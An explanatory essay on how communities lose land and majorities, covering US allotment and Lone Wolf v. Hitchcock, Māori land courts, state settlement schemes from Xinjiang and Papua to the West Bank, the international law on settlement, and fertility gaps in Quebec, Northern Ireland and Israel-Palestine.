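The main method was allotment, the division of land that a people held in common into individually owned plots. A few treaties had provided for it since 1798, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, but Congress made it general policy with the Dawes Act of 1887. Many supporters thought common ownership backward and expected private property to turn Indians into settled farmers. Others wanted land for settlers, railways and mines. The historian Francis Paul Prucha concluded that eastern humanitarians, not westerners who wanted land,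 had pushed the act through Congress. A University of Virginia project on Indian land sales cites one of the policy's architects, John Wesley Powell, who argued that taking the land would destroy tribal identity and so make assimilation easier.

### From common land to private plots

The president could order allotment on any reservation where he thought it would benefit the residents. A head of family received 160 acres, a single adult or an orphan 80, and any other child 40. People could choose their own plots, but if they had not done so within four years, an agent could choose for them, according to Hanover College's *The Dawes Severalty Act*. A family therefore could not keep the reservation undivided by refusing to choose.

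Because the plots had a fixed size, large reservations had a great deal of land left over. For example, a reservation of 500,000 acres might have 1,000 residents, made up of 250 heads of family, their 250 wives, 100 single adults and 400 children. The heads of family would receive 40,000 acres in total, the single adults 8,000 and the children 16,000, while the wives would receive nothing. That would leave 436,000 acres, or 87 per cent of the reservation, as "surplus".

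The government could negotiate with the tribe to buy the surplus land and then sell it to settlers in tracts of up to 160 acres. It held the proceeds for the tribe, but Congress could spend them on the tribe's "education and civilization". The Indian Land Tenure Foundation says that on many reservations the surplus included the most productive land.

The allotted plots had more protection at first. The government held the legal title in trust for 25 years, and any contract to sell the land during that time was void. The owner would then receive full title. Reformers hoped families would learn to farm during the trust period, but the act provided no training or equipment, and much of the land was unsuitable for crops.

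Congress soon allowed sales before the 25 years were up. From 1902, heirs could sell inherited land that was still in trust. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior end the trust early for any owner he judged "competent", without the owner's consent or knowledge. A 1907 law let "non-competent" owners sell too, under the secretary's rules, so officials could make a sale possible whether or not they judged the owner competent.

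Early release from trust exposed owners to taxes and creditors. Land in trust was exempt from property tax, but once the owner received a patent, the deed that gave full title, the county could tax the land and the owner could mortgage it. Some owners still believed that their land was in trust and learned of the tax only when the county auctioned the plot to collect the unpaid tax. The University of Virginia project quotes an official who wrote that a Coeur d'Alene woman "should be given her patent although she does not want it".

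The Dawes Act exempted the Cherokees, Creeks and several other nations in what is now Oklahoma. In 1893 President Grover Cleveland appointed a commission to negotiate with five of these nations. Their members eventually received shares of the common property. In exchange, according to DocsTeach's *Dawes Act*, the nations had to abolish their tribal governments.

### Lone Wolf and the three-quarters rule

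Some tribes had a treaty right to refuse to give up land. Under the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the Kiowas and Comanches could give up land they held in common only if at least three-quarters of the adult men on the reservation signed. The Apaches later joined them on the reservation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) records what happened to that rule. In 1892 three federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to divide the reservation and sell the surplus land. The local Indian agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so by that count 81 per cent had signed. The agreement promised land to the agent, although Congress later removed that clause. The price was $2 million for about 2.15 million usable acres, or 93 cents an acre. The Indians said the interpreters had told them $2.50 an acre.

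In 1899 the Senate asked whether enough men had signed the agreement. The secretary of the interior found a payment roll from early 1893 that listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short, or 87 short if men of 18 counted as adults. That October a council of 571 men asked Congress not to go ahead with the agreement. They pointed out that the climate made crops unreliable and that anyone living there would have to raise cattle, which needed far more land than the plots provided.

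Congress ratified the agreement in June 1900 by adding it to a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. The ratified version set aside 480,000 acres for common grazing, which the original had not. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the following year, and the government opened the surplus land to settlers while his appeal was pending.

The court declined to examine the claims of fraud or the missing signatures. Justice Edward White wrote that Congress had full authority over tribal property and could override a treaty. He called the exchange of land for money "a mere change in the form of investment". Judges had to presume that Congress had acted in good faith, and anyone it had injured had to ask Congress for relief. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*, Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90 per cent between 1887 and 1934.

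The Dawes Act had required the government to negotiate for surplus land. After Lone Wolf, tribes negotiated knowing that Congress could take the land at its own price if they refused.

### How much land went, and by which route

*Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a page from the US agency FEMA, also gives the usual totals of 138 and 48 million acres. That is a loss of 65 per cent over 47 years, or about 2.2 per cent a year, a rate that halves a people's land roughly every 31 years. The totals are approximate, since the University of Virginia project gives a larger loss, from 148 to 38 million acres.

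Only a minority of the loss came from individual owners selling their plots. Of the 90 million acres lost, the Indian Land Tenure Foundation attributes 60 million to surplus land and 27 million to the later laws that released allotted plots from trust, which leaves 3 million unexplained. Roughly two-thirds of the loss therefore came from transfers between tribes and the government, many of them under pressure.

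The individual owners still lost most of the land they had received. An encyclopedia entry, *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, puts the allotted land at about 41 million acres. If the two figures cover the same plots, they had lost two-thirds of it by 1934. In 1920, white tenants leased almost a quarter of the land that Indians still owned.

Allotment came late in a long history of land loss. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, the sociologist Justin Farrell and colleagues compared the historical territories of tribes in the contiguous United States with the lands those tribes hold today. They estimated that the total area had shrunk by 98.9 per cent, and that 42 per cent of the tribes had no recognized land left. Tribes had moved an average of 239 kilometres, often to places with more extreme heat and less rain. The comparison covers massacre, expulsion and purchase together, so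 it doesn't show how much land was lost through sales.

In 1928 a government-commissioned study, the Meriam Report, sharply criticized allotment, and in 1934 Congress ended it with the Indian Reorganization Act. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the act banned further allotment of reservations, extended existing trusts indefinitely and allowed the government to return unsold surplus land to tribes. Land could still leave trust if a non-Indian inherited it or the owner asked for its release.

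The long decline then largely stopped. Riley (2023), in *Before Mine!*, puts tribal land in the lower 48 states at around 60 million acres today. Weak demand for farmland during the Depression probably helped slow the losses at first. But they did not resume on the old scale when demand recovered, which suggests that the rules on sale had mattered a great deal.

### One plot, sixty-four owners

Plots that stayed in trust instead gained more owners with each generation. The Dawes Act applied state inheritance law to them, and few owners left wills, so each plot usually passed to all the heirs together. If a man left 160 acres to four children, and each heir in the next two generations also had four children, the plot would end up with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 owners. Each would own a sixty-fourth of every acre, equivalent to 2.5 acres in total, rather than a separate piece of land. No one could build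 a house or plant a field without the others' agreement.

If a rancher rents the whole plot for $640 a year, each of its 64 owners gets $10. Two generations later there are 1,024 owners, who get about 63 cents each. The government has to trace them all and keep their accounts, which can cost more than the rent.

In Hodel v. Irving (1987), the smallest share in dispute was 1/3645 of a 320-acre tract and was worth $12.30. The court cited 1960 studies that found that half of the roughly 12 million acres of allotted trust land had divided ownership, and that more than 3 million acres had over six heirs to a parcel.

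Divided inheritance also made sales more likely. Under the 1902 law, a single "competent" heir could demand the sale of the whole plot. If each heir independently has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to sell, the chance that at least one wants to is about 19 per cent with four heirs and 96 per cent with 64.

Congress tried to reverse the process in 1983 by ordering that very small shares pass to the tribe, without compensation, when their owner died. The Supreme Court struck this down in Hodel v. Irving as a taking of private property, and in 1997 it rejected an amended version too. The justices were reasonably concerned about people who wanted to leave something to their children. But in 1903 the same court had let Congress sell a tribe's common land against the tribe's will, without the protection it now gave individual owners.

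The government later began buying the shares. MPR News' *Feds begin process to clear titles on Indian-owned lands* (2012) reported a plan to spend $1.9 billion on this as part of settling a lawsuit over decades of mismanagement. The programme returned the equivalent of nearly 3 million acres to tribes before it ended in 2022.

Protection from sale also has an economic cost. The economists Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard used satellite images to compare allotted plots still in trust with plots on the same reservations that had gained full title. They found more farming and building on the plots with full title. Owners in trust cannot easily mortgage land to pay for improvements, and shared ownership makes decisions harder. But more farming and building does not show that the original families were better off, because many of the plots with full title now belong to other people.

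### New Zealand's ten owners

New Zealand began from a similar position. In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, the Crown promised Māori possession of their lands and reserved for itself the first right to buy them. The Native Lands Acts of 1862 and 1865 ended that right and created the Native Land Court to decide who owned each block under Māori custom. Owners with a certificate from the court could sell to anyone.

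Land usually belonged to a hapū, a kin group whose members had overlapping rights to garden, fish or gather there. The 1865 act let the court name at most ten owners for a block. Large blocks could go to a whole tribe, but judges seldom used this exception. Many Māori regarded the named owners as trustees for everyone else, but the law treated them as outright owners who could sell without asking the rest.

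A buyer who might once have needed the agreement of 300 people now needed ten signatures. Traders gave the named owners credit and took their land when the owners could not pay. The court process also put claimants in debt, because they had to pay for surveys and spend weeks in town during hearings. People who did not want to sell still had to attend, because the court might otherwise award their land to a rival claimant.

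In 1873, Parliament replaced the ten-owner rule with a requirement to list every owner. This was fairer, but it gave each person a separate interest that land agents could buy. Once a buyer had enough of these interests, the court could split off a matching part of the block. Henry Sewell, the minister of justice, had said in 1870 that the earlier legislation aimed both to open Māori land to colonization and to break down communal ownership.

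Māori held about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860, about 40 per cent in 1890 and 9 per cent in 1939. Part of the early loss was land the Crown confiscated during the wars of the 1860s, but the Crown and private settlers also kept buying land. Māori had competing buyers, unlike American tribes, which may have raised some prices, but they still lost most of their land.

### How voluntary were the sales?

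Owners lost the 27 million acres in very different ways. Some lost their plots at tax auctions without agreeing to sell. Others sold only because they had no income and nothing else to sell. Still others probably didn't want to farm and were glad of the money. Officials counted all of these as lawful transfers, so we can learn little from the total about how many owners consented.

The legal historian Stuart Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), places transfers of Indian land to settlers on a range between contract and conquest, rather than classing them simply as sales or thefts. At one end, two parties of similar strength agree on a price, and at the other, the stronger party dictates it. As settlers gained power, transfers moved towards conquest, although the paperwork changed much less. Munshi (2022), in *Dispossession*, cites Banner's account of how settlers transformed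 American legal institutions to acquire Indian land.

On Banner's range from contract to conquest, the Illinois nation's sale of 1773, made after a month of public negotiation, lies fairly near the contract end. The Kiowa agreement started somewhere in the middle in 1892 and had moved close to conquest by 1901, when settlers arrived over the tribes' recorded objection. The range has no obvious point at which a sale stops being valid, so it helps to ask what would have happened if the seller had refused. The Illinois would have kept their land, at least for a while, whereas the Kiowas lost theirs despite refusing.

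The political theorist Robert Nichols doubts that unfair bargaining is the whole problem. His book *Theft Is Property!* (2020) starts from an objection that critics often raise against indigenous land claims. The critics say that a people who did not regard land as property cannot have had it stolen from them, and that a people who did cannot also argue that no one can own land.

Nichols answers that colonial law created the property and transferred it in the same process. People who had lived on the land without a marketable title received one, under conditions where they could do little with it except sell. They became the land's "original owners" only in retrospect, when they lost it. He calls this "recursive dispossession" because each round of taking creates the ownership it seems to presuppose.

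Allotment fits this description closely. In 1890, a Kiowa family could graze cattle across the reservation but had no plot to sell. About ten years later, it had a plot that it would eventually be free to sell, but the land was too small for a herd and too dry for reliable crops. The theory also doesn't depend on bad motives, which matters because many supporters of the Dawes Act thought they were helping.

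Riley, a law professor and chief justice of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation's supreme court, argues that indigenous property systems are older than the Anglo-American one and mostly collective. Tribes had boundaries and rules about who could use what, and the Medicine Lodge treaty recognized common ownership in writing. Nichols's account is therefore weaker if it implies that Indians had no property before the colonists gave it to them. In many places, it is more accurate to say that the law replaced property that was hard to sell with property that was easy to sell.

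### When each sale suits the seller

A community can lose its land even if every seller is fully informed, free to refuse and satisfied with the price. Suppose 100 families own plots on a reservation. Each plot is worth $1,000 to the family that lives on it, and settlers offer $1,500 for it. Every sale costs each of the other families $20, because it breaks up grazing land, reduces support for a school or weakens the tribe's authority over the area.

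Each family gains $500 by selling, whatever its neighbours do, so each has a reason to sell. But each sale costs the other 99 families $1,980 in total. If all 100 sell, each family gains $500 from its own sale and loses $1,980 from the others', which leaves it $1,480 worse off than if nobody had sold. This happens without anyone making a mistake or breaking a promise. The buyer pays for the plots but not for what the community loses.

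If the families owned the land together and voted on a single offer for all of it, they would refuse $1,500 a plot. Once the land is divided, a buyer can instead approach the families one at a time, starting with the one that most needs cash. Each sale may also make the next one easier, because a family surrounded by settlers' fences can no longer graze cattle, which makes its plot worth less to it.

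On American reservations, land sales affected tribal government as well as farming. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation notes that Indian nations' inherent sovereignty came to be limited to land held in trust. Many reservations became a checkerboard of trust land and private plots, with non-Indians owning large parts. A man who sold 80 acres to pay a debt could shrink the area where his tribe exercised authority, even though he had no power to transfer that authority himself.

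Common ownership has drawbacks for its members. A member who wants to leave may be unable to take her share with her, and a majority can refuse a sale that a poor family badly needs. Common ownership can also concentrate power in the people who speak for the group, as happened with the ten named owners in New Zealand. Forbidding sales to outsiders helps a group keep its land, but it brings some of these problems.

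A rule like this protects a community only if outsiders cannot cancel it. The Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches had a strict one, but Congress, where they had no vote, could set it aside.

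## Can a state change a region's majority by moving its own citizens there?

The settlers who took up surplus land on the Kiowa reservation came because they wanted farms. In other cases, a government feared losing a region, often along a border, and looked for citizens willing to move there. Some of these governments changed the region's majority within a few decades, while others spent a great deal of money and attracted hardly anyone.

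Lachlan McNamee, the political scientist who criticized Wolfe, tries to explain both outcomes in *Settling for Less* (2023). He argues that the outcome depends on how threatened a government feels and how many of its citizens are willing to move.

### Why states send settlers and why they stop

A government that fears rebellion or a rival state wants loyal people in the region. It cannot easily tell who is loyal, so it uses ethnicity as a rough guide and sends members of the group that runs the country. According to Choquette, McNamee expects governments to send settlers when the threat is moderate. A secure government tries to assimilate the residents instead, and one under severe threat may turn to genocide.

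In *Why states colonize*, McNamee argues that free land is enough to attract settlers from a poor country. As the country grows richer, its cities offer a better life than a distant farm, so the government has to pay more for each settler. The review in Spectre reports that in McNamee's data, large-scale settlement becomes rare once national income passes about $6,000 per head. Democracy and anticolonial principles make little difference. Indonesia, for example, hosted the Bandung conference against colonialism in 1955 but was settling West Papua a generation later.

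Choquette finds part of McNamee's theory circular. He counts a group as indigenous if its loyalty is in doubt, it has ties to a foreign state's rulers, or it lives on valuable resources, and then uses the same conditions to explain why states colonize it. She also notes that he never asks what Papuans or Uyghurs think of his explanation.

### China and the Soviet Union after 1959

McNamee and Zhang (2019), in *Demographic Engineering and International Conflict*, tested the security half of the theory on a case where the threat appeared suddenly. China and the Soviet Union fell out in 1959, mainly over ideology and foreign policy, and did not begin to reconcile until 1982. Using yearly figures for 29 Chinese provinces from 1949 to 1985, they compared changes in the four provinces that bordered the Soviet Union with changes in the other 25. If migration rose by 15 per cent in the border provinces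 and 5 per cent elsewhere, for example, they would attribute the extra 10 points to the split. This assumes that migration would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

Between 1953 and 1982, the population share of the Han, China's majority ethnic group, rose by roughly 40 per cent more in the border provinces than elsewhere. A second estimate, based on an artificial comparison group built from the other provinces, was that the four border provinces had 1.3 million extra people.

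McNamee and Zhang then looked at individual counties in Xinjiang, in the far north-west. Mountains protected the southern part of Xinjiang's Soviet border, while the northern part crossed open pasture. The Han share rose about 14 per cent in counties along the open stretch, twice the average for Xinjiang. Han settlement was also heavier in counties with more ethnic Russians, whose numbers fell by nearly half. The researchers found no such pattern for Kazakhs or Uyghurs, who also had kin across the border, and concluded that the Chinese government worried most about minorities whose kin held power in Moscow.

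The Soviet government seems to have done much the same. Each of the four Russian regions bordering China in the Far East gained an estimated 157,000 to 240,000 more ethnic Russians than it otherwise would have, and the Chinese population there fell by about a third. This evidence is weaker because it rests on only five censuses over fifty years.

China's great famine began at almost the same time as the split and may also explain some of the migration. McNamee and Zhang adjusted for death rates and grain output, and they point out that migration to the border provinces dropped after 1982, which the famine cannot explain. But China's market reforms were drawing workers to the eastern cities by then, so the drop could reflect less fear of the Soviet Union, more prosperity in the east, or both. China and the Soviet Union could also direct people to the frontier in ways that most governments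 cannot.

### Two halves of one island

In New Guinea, a poor colonizer and a rich one both wanted settlers. Indonesia took over the western half from the Netherlands in 1963, and Australia governed the eastern half until 1975. Indonesia increased its settlement programme after Papuan separatists crossed the border in 1984, sending people mainly to the lowlands near the border and to areas rich in resources. Australia offered land and subsidies, but few white farmers came and most of those soon left.

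McNamee estimates that each country spent about $1.5 billion. Indonesia moved 300,000 people at $5,000 each, while Australia attracted 1,500 at $1 million each. These totals may be inexact. The review in Spectre gives $5,000 as the cost per family, which would reduce Indonesia's total to about $300 million if families averaged five people. It also traces the $1 million to a 1953 forecast of what Australia would need to spend on each settler. But the gap in cost per settler is so wide that these doubts hardly affect the argument.

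In the Spectre review, Richard Solomon objects that McNamee neglects the residents' choices, and he compares two movements to show why they matter. Black South Africans could strike, but Palestinians had less power to do so because Jewish employers mostly excluded them, and their leaders relied more on armed struggle. Resistance can also either increase settlement or help end it. The 1984 incursion in Papua led Indonesia to send more settlers, but a Palestinian uprising helped persuade Israel to withdraw its settlers from Gaza. McNamee's theory explains Indonesia's response better than Israel's.

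### Latvia, 1935 to 1989

Latvians made up about three-quarters of Latvia's population in the 1935 census and 52 per cent in the 1989 census. Over the same period, the Russian share rose from about a tenth to 34 per cent.

Migration was only part of the cause. The Soviet Union annexed Latvia in 1940 and deported about 15,000 people in June 1941. During the German occupation that followed, the Nazis and local collaborators murdered about 70,000 Jews, and well over 100,000 people fled west as the Soviet army returned. The Soviets deported another 42,000 people in March 1949. There were fewer ethnic Latvians in 1989 than in 1935.

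Most of the newcomers came for work. Moscow built factories that needed more workers than Latvia had, and offered jobs and housing in a republic with higher living standards than most of the Soviet Union. Soviet officials described this as industrial development and cooperation among Soviet peoples. Historians disagree about whether they also meant to make Latvians a minority. In 1959, Latvian communists around Eduards Berklavs tried to limit migration to Riga, and the leadership removed them. Whatever Moscow first intended, it knew by then that migration was changing Latvia, and it did not let Latvians stop it.

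### Xinjiang since 1949

Xinjiang was about 7 per cent Han in 1953 and about 40 per cent in 1982. The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, fell from about three-quarters of the population in 1953 to 45 per cent in 2020, losing their majority although the Han never became one.

Under Mao, the government urged young Han to "support the borderlands" and assigned about 80 per cent of those who went to Xinjiang to the Production and Construction Corps. This paramilitary organization ran state farms with their own schools, clinics and administration, almost entirely apart from the local population. Some people called the policy "mixing sand". The residents had no vote on it, and the army that had taken control of the region in 1949 backed it.

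The Chinese government says Xinjiang has long been part of China and that the Corps reclaimed wasteland, guarded the frontier and brought development. Many Uyghurs abroad call the policy colonization. Population and Security's *Why Demographic Changes Matters for Security Studies* links the population change to violent clashes since 2009 in which attackers targeted Han migrants.

McNamee argues that China lost the ability to settle Xinjiang as its eastern cities grew, and then turned to mass detention, which Beijing called vocational training, and to restrictions on births. The censuses support him only in part, because prosperity seems to have slowed Han settlement without ending it. The Han share of the region's population fell to about 38 per cent in 1990 but had recovered by 2000, and it reached 42 per cent in 2020. The Han population grew by about two million in the 2010s, and Chinese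 officials attributed most of that growth to migration.

### Indonesia and Papua

Indonesia's transmigration programme, for moving people from crowded islands such as Java to less populated ones, goes back to a Dutch scheme of 1905. Successive governments have said it relieves poverty and spreads development. Settlers typically received free transport, a house, about two hectares of land and food until the first harvests.

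Indigenous Papuans were about 96 per cent of western New Guinea's population in 1971 and about two-thirds in 2010. By then they were a minority in several coastal towns and lowland districts, while the highlands remained overwhelmingly Papuan. Transmigration explains only part of the change, because many traders and workers came without government help once the region had roads, markets and soldiers to protect them.

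Indonesia's settlement programme in Papua depended on armed control. In 1969 Indonesian officials selected about 1,000 Papuans to decide the territory's future, and all of them voted under military pressure to stay with Indonesia. Choquette writes that Indonesian policy in Papua has led to tens of thousands of indigenous deaths.

Settlers did not always get what the government promised them, either. Republika's *Setelah Menunggu hingga 34 Tahun, 1.570 Keluarga Transmigran Peroleh Kepastian Hak* (2026) reports that 1,570 transmigrant families received secure land rights in November 2026, some after waiting 34 years.

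President Joko Widodo stopped sending transmigrants to Papua in 2015. When his successor, Prabowo Subianto, created a separate transmigration ministry in 2024, many Papuans protested because they feared a return to the old policy. The minister, Iftitah Sulaiman Suryanagara, says in Okezone's *Menteri Iftitah Bidik Transmigrasi Jadi Motor Ekonomi Kawasan* (2026) that earlier governments moved people first and looked for work for them afterwards, whereas his ministry will prepare industries, schools, clinics and jobs before it places anyone. *Pemerintah Sebut Transmigrasi Perpindahan Penduduk dari Miskin Jadi Sejahtera* (Firdaus, 2026) describes the aim as benefiting local people as well as transmigrants.

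The ministry now prioritizes Papua. It cut the number of sites for its expert teams from 154 in 2025 to 53 in 2026 to concentrate there, according to Antara News' *Ministry prioritizes Papua in 2026 transmigration development efforts* (2026). The teams' roughly 1,400 academics and students study transmigration areas and advise on development. In Fakfak, in West Papua province, recent projects include two solar power plants and help for small food businesses. Okezone's *2 PLTS Dibangun di Kawasan Transmigrasi Papua* (2026) quotes a district official who welcomed the assistance, including the assistance for indigenous Papuans.

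This work is very different from the mass settlement of the 1980s. But the programme still includes placing people, and new industries could attract migrants even if the government sends none. How many Papuans get the new jobs may matter more than how many official transmigrants arrive.

### The West Bank

No Israeli civilians lived in the West Bank when Israel captured it from Jordan in 1967. *Israel’s expanding settlement enterprise in the West Bank* (2026), an AFP analysis in Arab News, counts more than 500,000 settlers there now, or 700,000 with East Jerusalem, alongside over three million Palestinians. TRT Haber's *İşgalci İsrail, 2026'da Batı Şeria'da 100'den fazla yasa dışı yerleşim birimi* (2026) gives a total of 770,000 settlers.

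Outside East Jerusalem, settlers are therefore about one-seventh of the population. Their number has grown by nearly 50 per cent since 2012, against 30 per cent for Palestinians. At those rates, they would need well over a century to match the Palestinian population. But they probably already outnumber Palestinians in Area C, the roughly 60 per cent of the territory where Israel kept full control under the Oslo accords of the 1990s. Settlements there can separate Palestinian towns from one another even without a Jewish majority in the West Bank as a whole.

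Israeli governments have justified settlement by security and by the Jewish people's historical ties to the land. Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich, who also oversees civilian affairs in the West Bank, openly says he wants to prevent a Palestinian state. JNS's *Israel advances 1,515 housing units in Samaria* (2026) reports that in November he defended new construction on the grounds that "this land belongs to us". In Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel approves plan to establish 13 new settlements in occupied West Bank*, Palestinian officials warn that more settlements will fragment the West Bank and cut East Jerusalem off from it.

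Israel still finds settlers, although McNamee's theory implies that such a rich country would struggle to. He attributes this to "commuter colonization". Many settlements are affordable suburbs within reach of jobs in Jerusalem or Tel Aviv, so residents can keep earning city wages.

A shortage of willing settlers matters less for the farming outposts that have driven recent expansion, because a few families with livestock can control a large area. Settlers set up these outposts without formal approval, often in the Jordan Valley or on hilltops. Farms make up more than two-thirds of new settlements since 2023.

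Force has been important to this expansion. AFP reports that Palestinian communities were driven off land where outposts now stand. The Irish Times' *Why is Israel poised to approve the biggest expansion* (2026) notes accusations that law enforcement ignores increasingly frequent settler attacks. Recently, settler families moved into eight buildings in a Palestinian neighbourhood near Jericho, and the army assigned three platoons to protect them. Palestinian land officials said they had issued no documents transferring the buildings, according to i24NEWS's *أكثر من 100 بؤرة استيطانية خلال 2026* (2026).

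Benjamin Netanyahu's government greatly increased the pace of settlement. Israeli authorities issued more than 23,000 construction permits in 2025, over three times the 2012 figure. Eichner (2026) revealed in *Government approved dozens of new West Bank settlements* that the cabinet had secretly approved 34 more settlements in March 2026, bringing its total to 103, and that in June it had budgeted 1.3 billion shekels for new neighbourhoods. The government also re-established four settlements that Israel had evacuated in 2005 and invited bids for more than 1,200 homes in E1, an area between Jerusalem and the settlement of Maale Adumim. By November 2026, the Israeli group Peace Now had counted at least 97 new outposts and farms that year.

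Netanyahu's bloc then won only 53 of parliament's 120 seats, according to The Straits Times' *Netanyahu bloc finishes in lead but short of majority* (2026). In early December, The Irish Times' *After Netanyahu* (2026) reported that Gadi Eisenkot, a centrist former general, was about to present a coalition. He has called construction in E1 a mistake, and the newspaper expects him to act against settler violence and dismantle illegal outposts. But he opposes a Palestinian state, and two of his coalition partners lead right-wing parties. His government may slow settlement expansion without removing the large settlements where most settlers live.

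### What international law forbids

The sixth paragraph of Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) forbids an occupying power to "deport or transfer parts of its own civilian population" into territory it occupies. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, makes such a transfer a war crime whether the occupier carries it out "directly or indirectly".

Israel has long argued that the Geneva rule concerns forced transfers, whereas its settlers moved by choice. It also argues that the West Bank had no recognized sovereign before 1967, so the territory is disputed rather than occupied. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the text. Article 49 uses "forcible" in its first paragraph, which protects the residents, but omits it from the sixth, which contains the rule on settlers.

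In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that the ban also applies when an occupier organizes or encourages its citizens' movement into occupied territory. It found that Israel's settlement policy violated Article 49. It also found, by 11 votes to 4, that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory was unlawful and, by 14 votes to 1, that Israel must stop new settlement and evacuate all settlers. Netanyahu rejected the opinion and said that Jews could not be occupiers in their own land. The opinion is not binding. Israel has not joined the Rome Statute, but the International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction because Palestine has.

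These rules apply to occupied territory, not to a state's own regions. Other governments recognize Xinjiang as part of China and Papua as part of Indonesia, so Article 49 does not protect Uyghurs or Papuans from settlement. Human rights law still forbids discrimination and forced removal, but it also gives citizens a right to move within their own country.

Sometimes the main dispute is whether a region is occupied. Latvia regards the whole Soviet period as an occupation, while Russia says Latvia joined lawfully. Morocco calls Western Sahara its southern provinces and has attracted settlers there with subsidies and tax exemptions. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for the indigenous Sahrawis, calls Morocco's presence an occupation. Settlers probably outnumber Sahrawis now, and a long-promised referendum stalled partly because the two sides could not agree on who should vote.

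### Why some settlement failed

Australia's effort in New Guinea failed because it could not attract enough people. Israel had a similar problem in Gaza, where the main settlement bloc was about two hours' drive from Tel Aviv. Despite tax breaks and subsidized mortgages, the settlers never numbered more than 10,000, and Palestinians outnumbered them by more than a hundred to one. When the uprising that began in 2000 made the settlers more expensive to defend, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon decided to remove them, and Israel withdrew in 2005. *Smotrich vows Jewish settlements in Gaza as party defies election polls* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Bezalel Smotrich wants to bring settlers back.

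Israel also gave up its settlements in the Sinai desert. McNamee attributes this to their remoteness, but Israel received a peace treaty with Egypt in return, which reduced the threat that had made the settlements seem useful.

The Soviet Union had no trouble attracting people to Latvia, but it could not count on their loyalty. In a March 1991 poll, about three-quarters of voters supported independence. Latvians were only a little over half the population, so many of the newcomers must have voted for it too. After independence, Latvia restored citizenship to people who had held it in 1940 and to their descendants. Most Soviet-era settlers therefore could not vote in the 1993 parliamentary election, although hundreds of thousands of them still lived there.

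## Can a group gain power by having more children?

A group with no state to send settlers can still try to outgrow its neighbours by having more children. Politicians and clergy have often urged their followers to have large families for this reason, and rival groups have often feared that those followers would do so.

### The arithmetic of a birth gap

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Suppose a group makes up 30 per cent of a population and has a rate of four, while everyone else has a rate of two. Out of 100 people, if half of each group are women, the group's 30 members will have 60 children and the other 70 people will have 70. The group's share of the children is 60 out of 130, or 46 per cent. If these rates hold, its share of the grandchildren is 120 out of 190, or 63 per cent. The ratio of the group to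 everyone else doubles with each generation.

The electorate changes more slowly. When the grandchildren are born, the group has 210 of the 420 people in all three generations, but only 90 of the 230 adults, or 39 per cent. If generations are 28 years apart, the group gains a majority of voters about 46 years after the first large families.

The calculation assumes that both groups die at the same rate and have children at the same age, that nobody migrates or changes identity, and that the gap in birth rates lasts. Small departures from these assumptions change the result a lot. If the group's birth rate drops to three children per woman in the second generation, its share of the grandchildren is 56 per cent instead of 63. If a quarter of its children in each generation grow up to join the others, its share rises only from 30 to 35 and then 39 per cent. If half of them leave, its share falls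 even though its women have twice as many children.

### Quebec and Northern Ireland

When France ceded Canada to Britain in 1763, about 70,000 French colonists lived there. Hardly any more came from France, yet by 1871 there were over a million French Canadians, so their number had doubled roughly every 27 years. British immigrants outnumbered them in Canada as a whole, but French Canadians kept a large majority in Quebec, which had its own legislature from 1867.

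French Canadian nationalists called this the "revenge of the cradle", a phrase that the Jesuit Louis Lalande popularized in 1918. The phrase describes the result better than the motive, since colonists in New France already had large families before the British conquest. They married young, had land to farm and belonged to a church that condemned contraception. Emigration also reduced what the group gained from its high birth rate. Around 900,000 people left Quebec for the United States between 1840 and 1930, and many of their descendants became English speakers.

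The birth gap closed quickly as schooling expanded in Quebec and the church lost influence over public life. Women there had about four children each in the late 1950s, around two by 1970 and 1.4 by the mid-1980s. The share of Canadians whose first language was French fell from 29 per cent in 1951 to about 20 per cent in 2021. Quebec's government turned to other ways to keep a French-speaking majority, including a 1977 law that required most immigrants' children to attend French schools.

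Catholics in Northern Ireland had larger families than Protestants, but for decades emigration offset much of the effect on their share of the population. That share was 33.5 per cent in the 1926 census and 34.9 per cent in 1961. By most estimates, more than half of emigrants were Catholic, partly because Catholics had worse access to jobs and housing. Their share rose faster once fewer of them left. In 2021, 45.7 per cent of people were Catholic or had grown up Catholic, against 43.5 per cent from Protestant and other Christian backgrounds. This was a gain of about 12 percentage points in 95 years, though the comparison is inexact because recent censuses count upbringing as well as current religion.

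There is little sign that Catholic couples planned this. Families were just as large across the border in the Irish Republic, where Catholics were already the overwhelming majority. The change did not produce a majority for Irish unity either. In 2021, only 29 per cent of people gave their national identity as Irish alone, while 32 per cent chose British alone and 20 per cent Northern Irish alone. The power-sharing rules of 1998 had also made a simple majority less valuable.

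### Israelis and Palestinians

In the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, leaders on both sides spoke of births as a weapon. The Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat liked to boast that "the womb of the Arab woman is my strongest weapon," according to the journalist Noorulain Khawaja (2018) in *The Politics of Demography in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*. INSS's *At Home and Abroad* recounts how the Zionist movement, which began as the smaller side, tried to catch up through immigration and by encouraging Jewish births.

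The demographer Philippe Fargues concluded in *Protracted National Conflict and Fertility Change* (2000) that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict had produced "excess fertility" on both sides. Encouraging births had become part of each nationalism, and institutions on each side lowered the cost of children by redistributing resources to families. Comparisons with Jews and Arabs elsewhere support his conclusion. According to an article in UnHerd, Jewish women have an average of 3.17 children in Israel and 1.5 in the United States and Britain, while Arab women have 3.49 in Palestine and 2.69 in Jordan.

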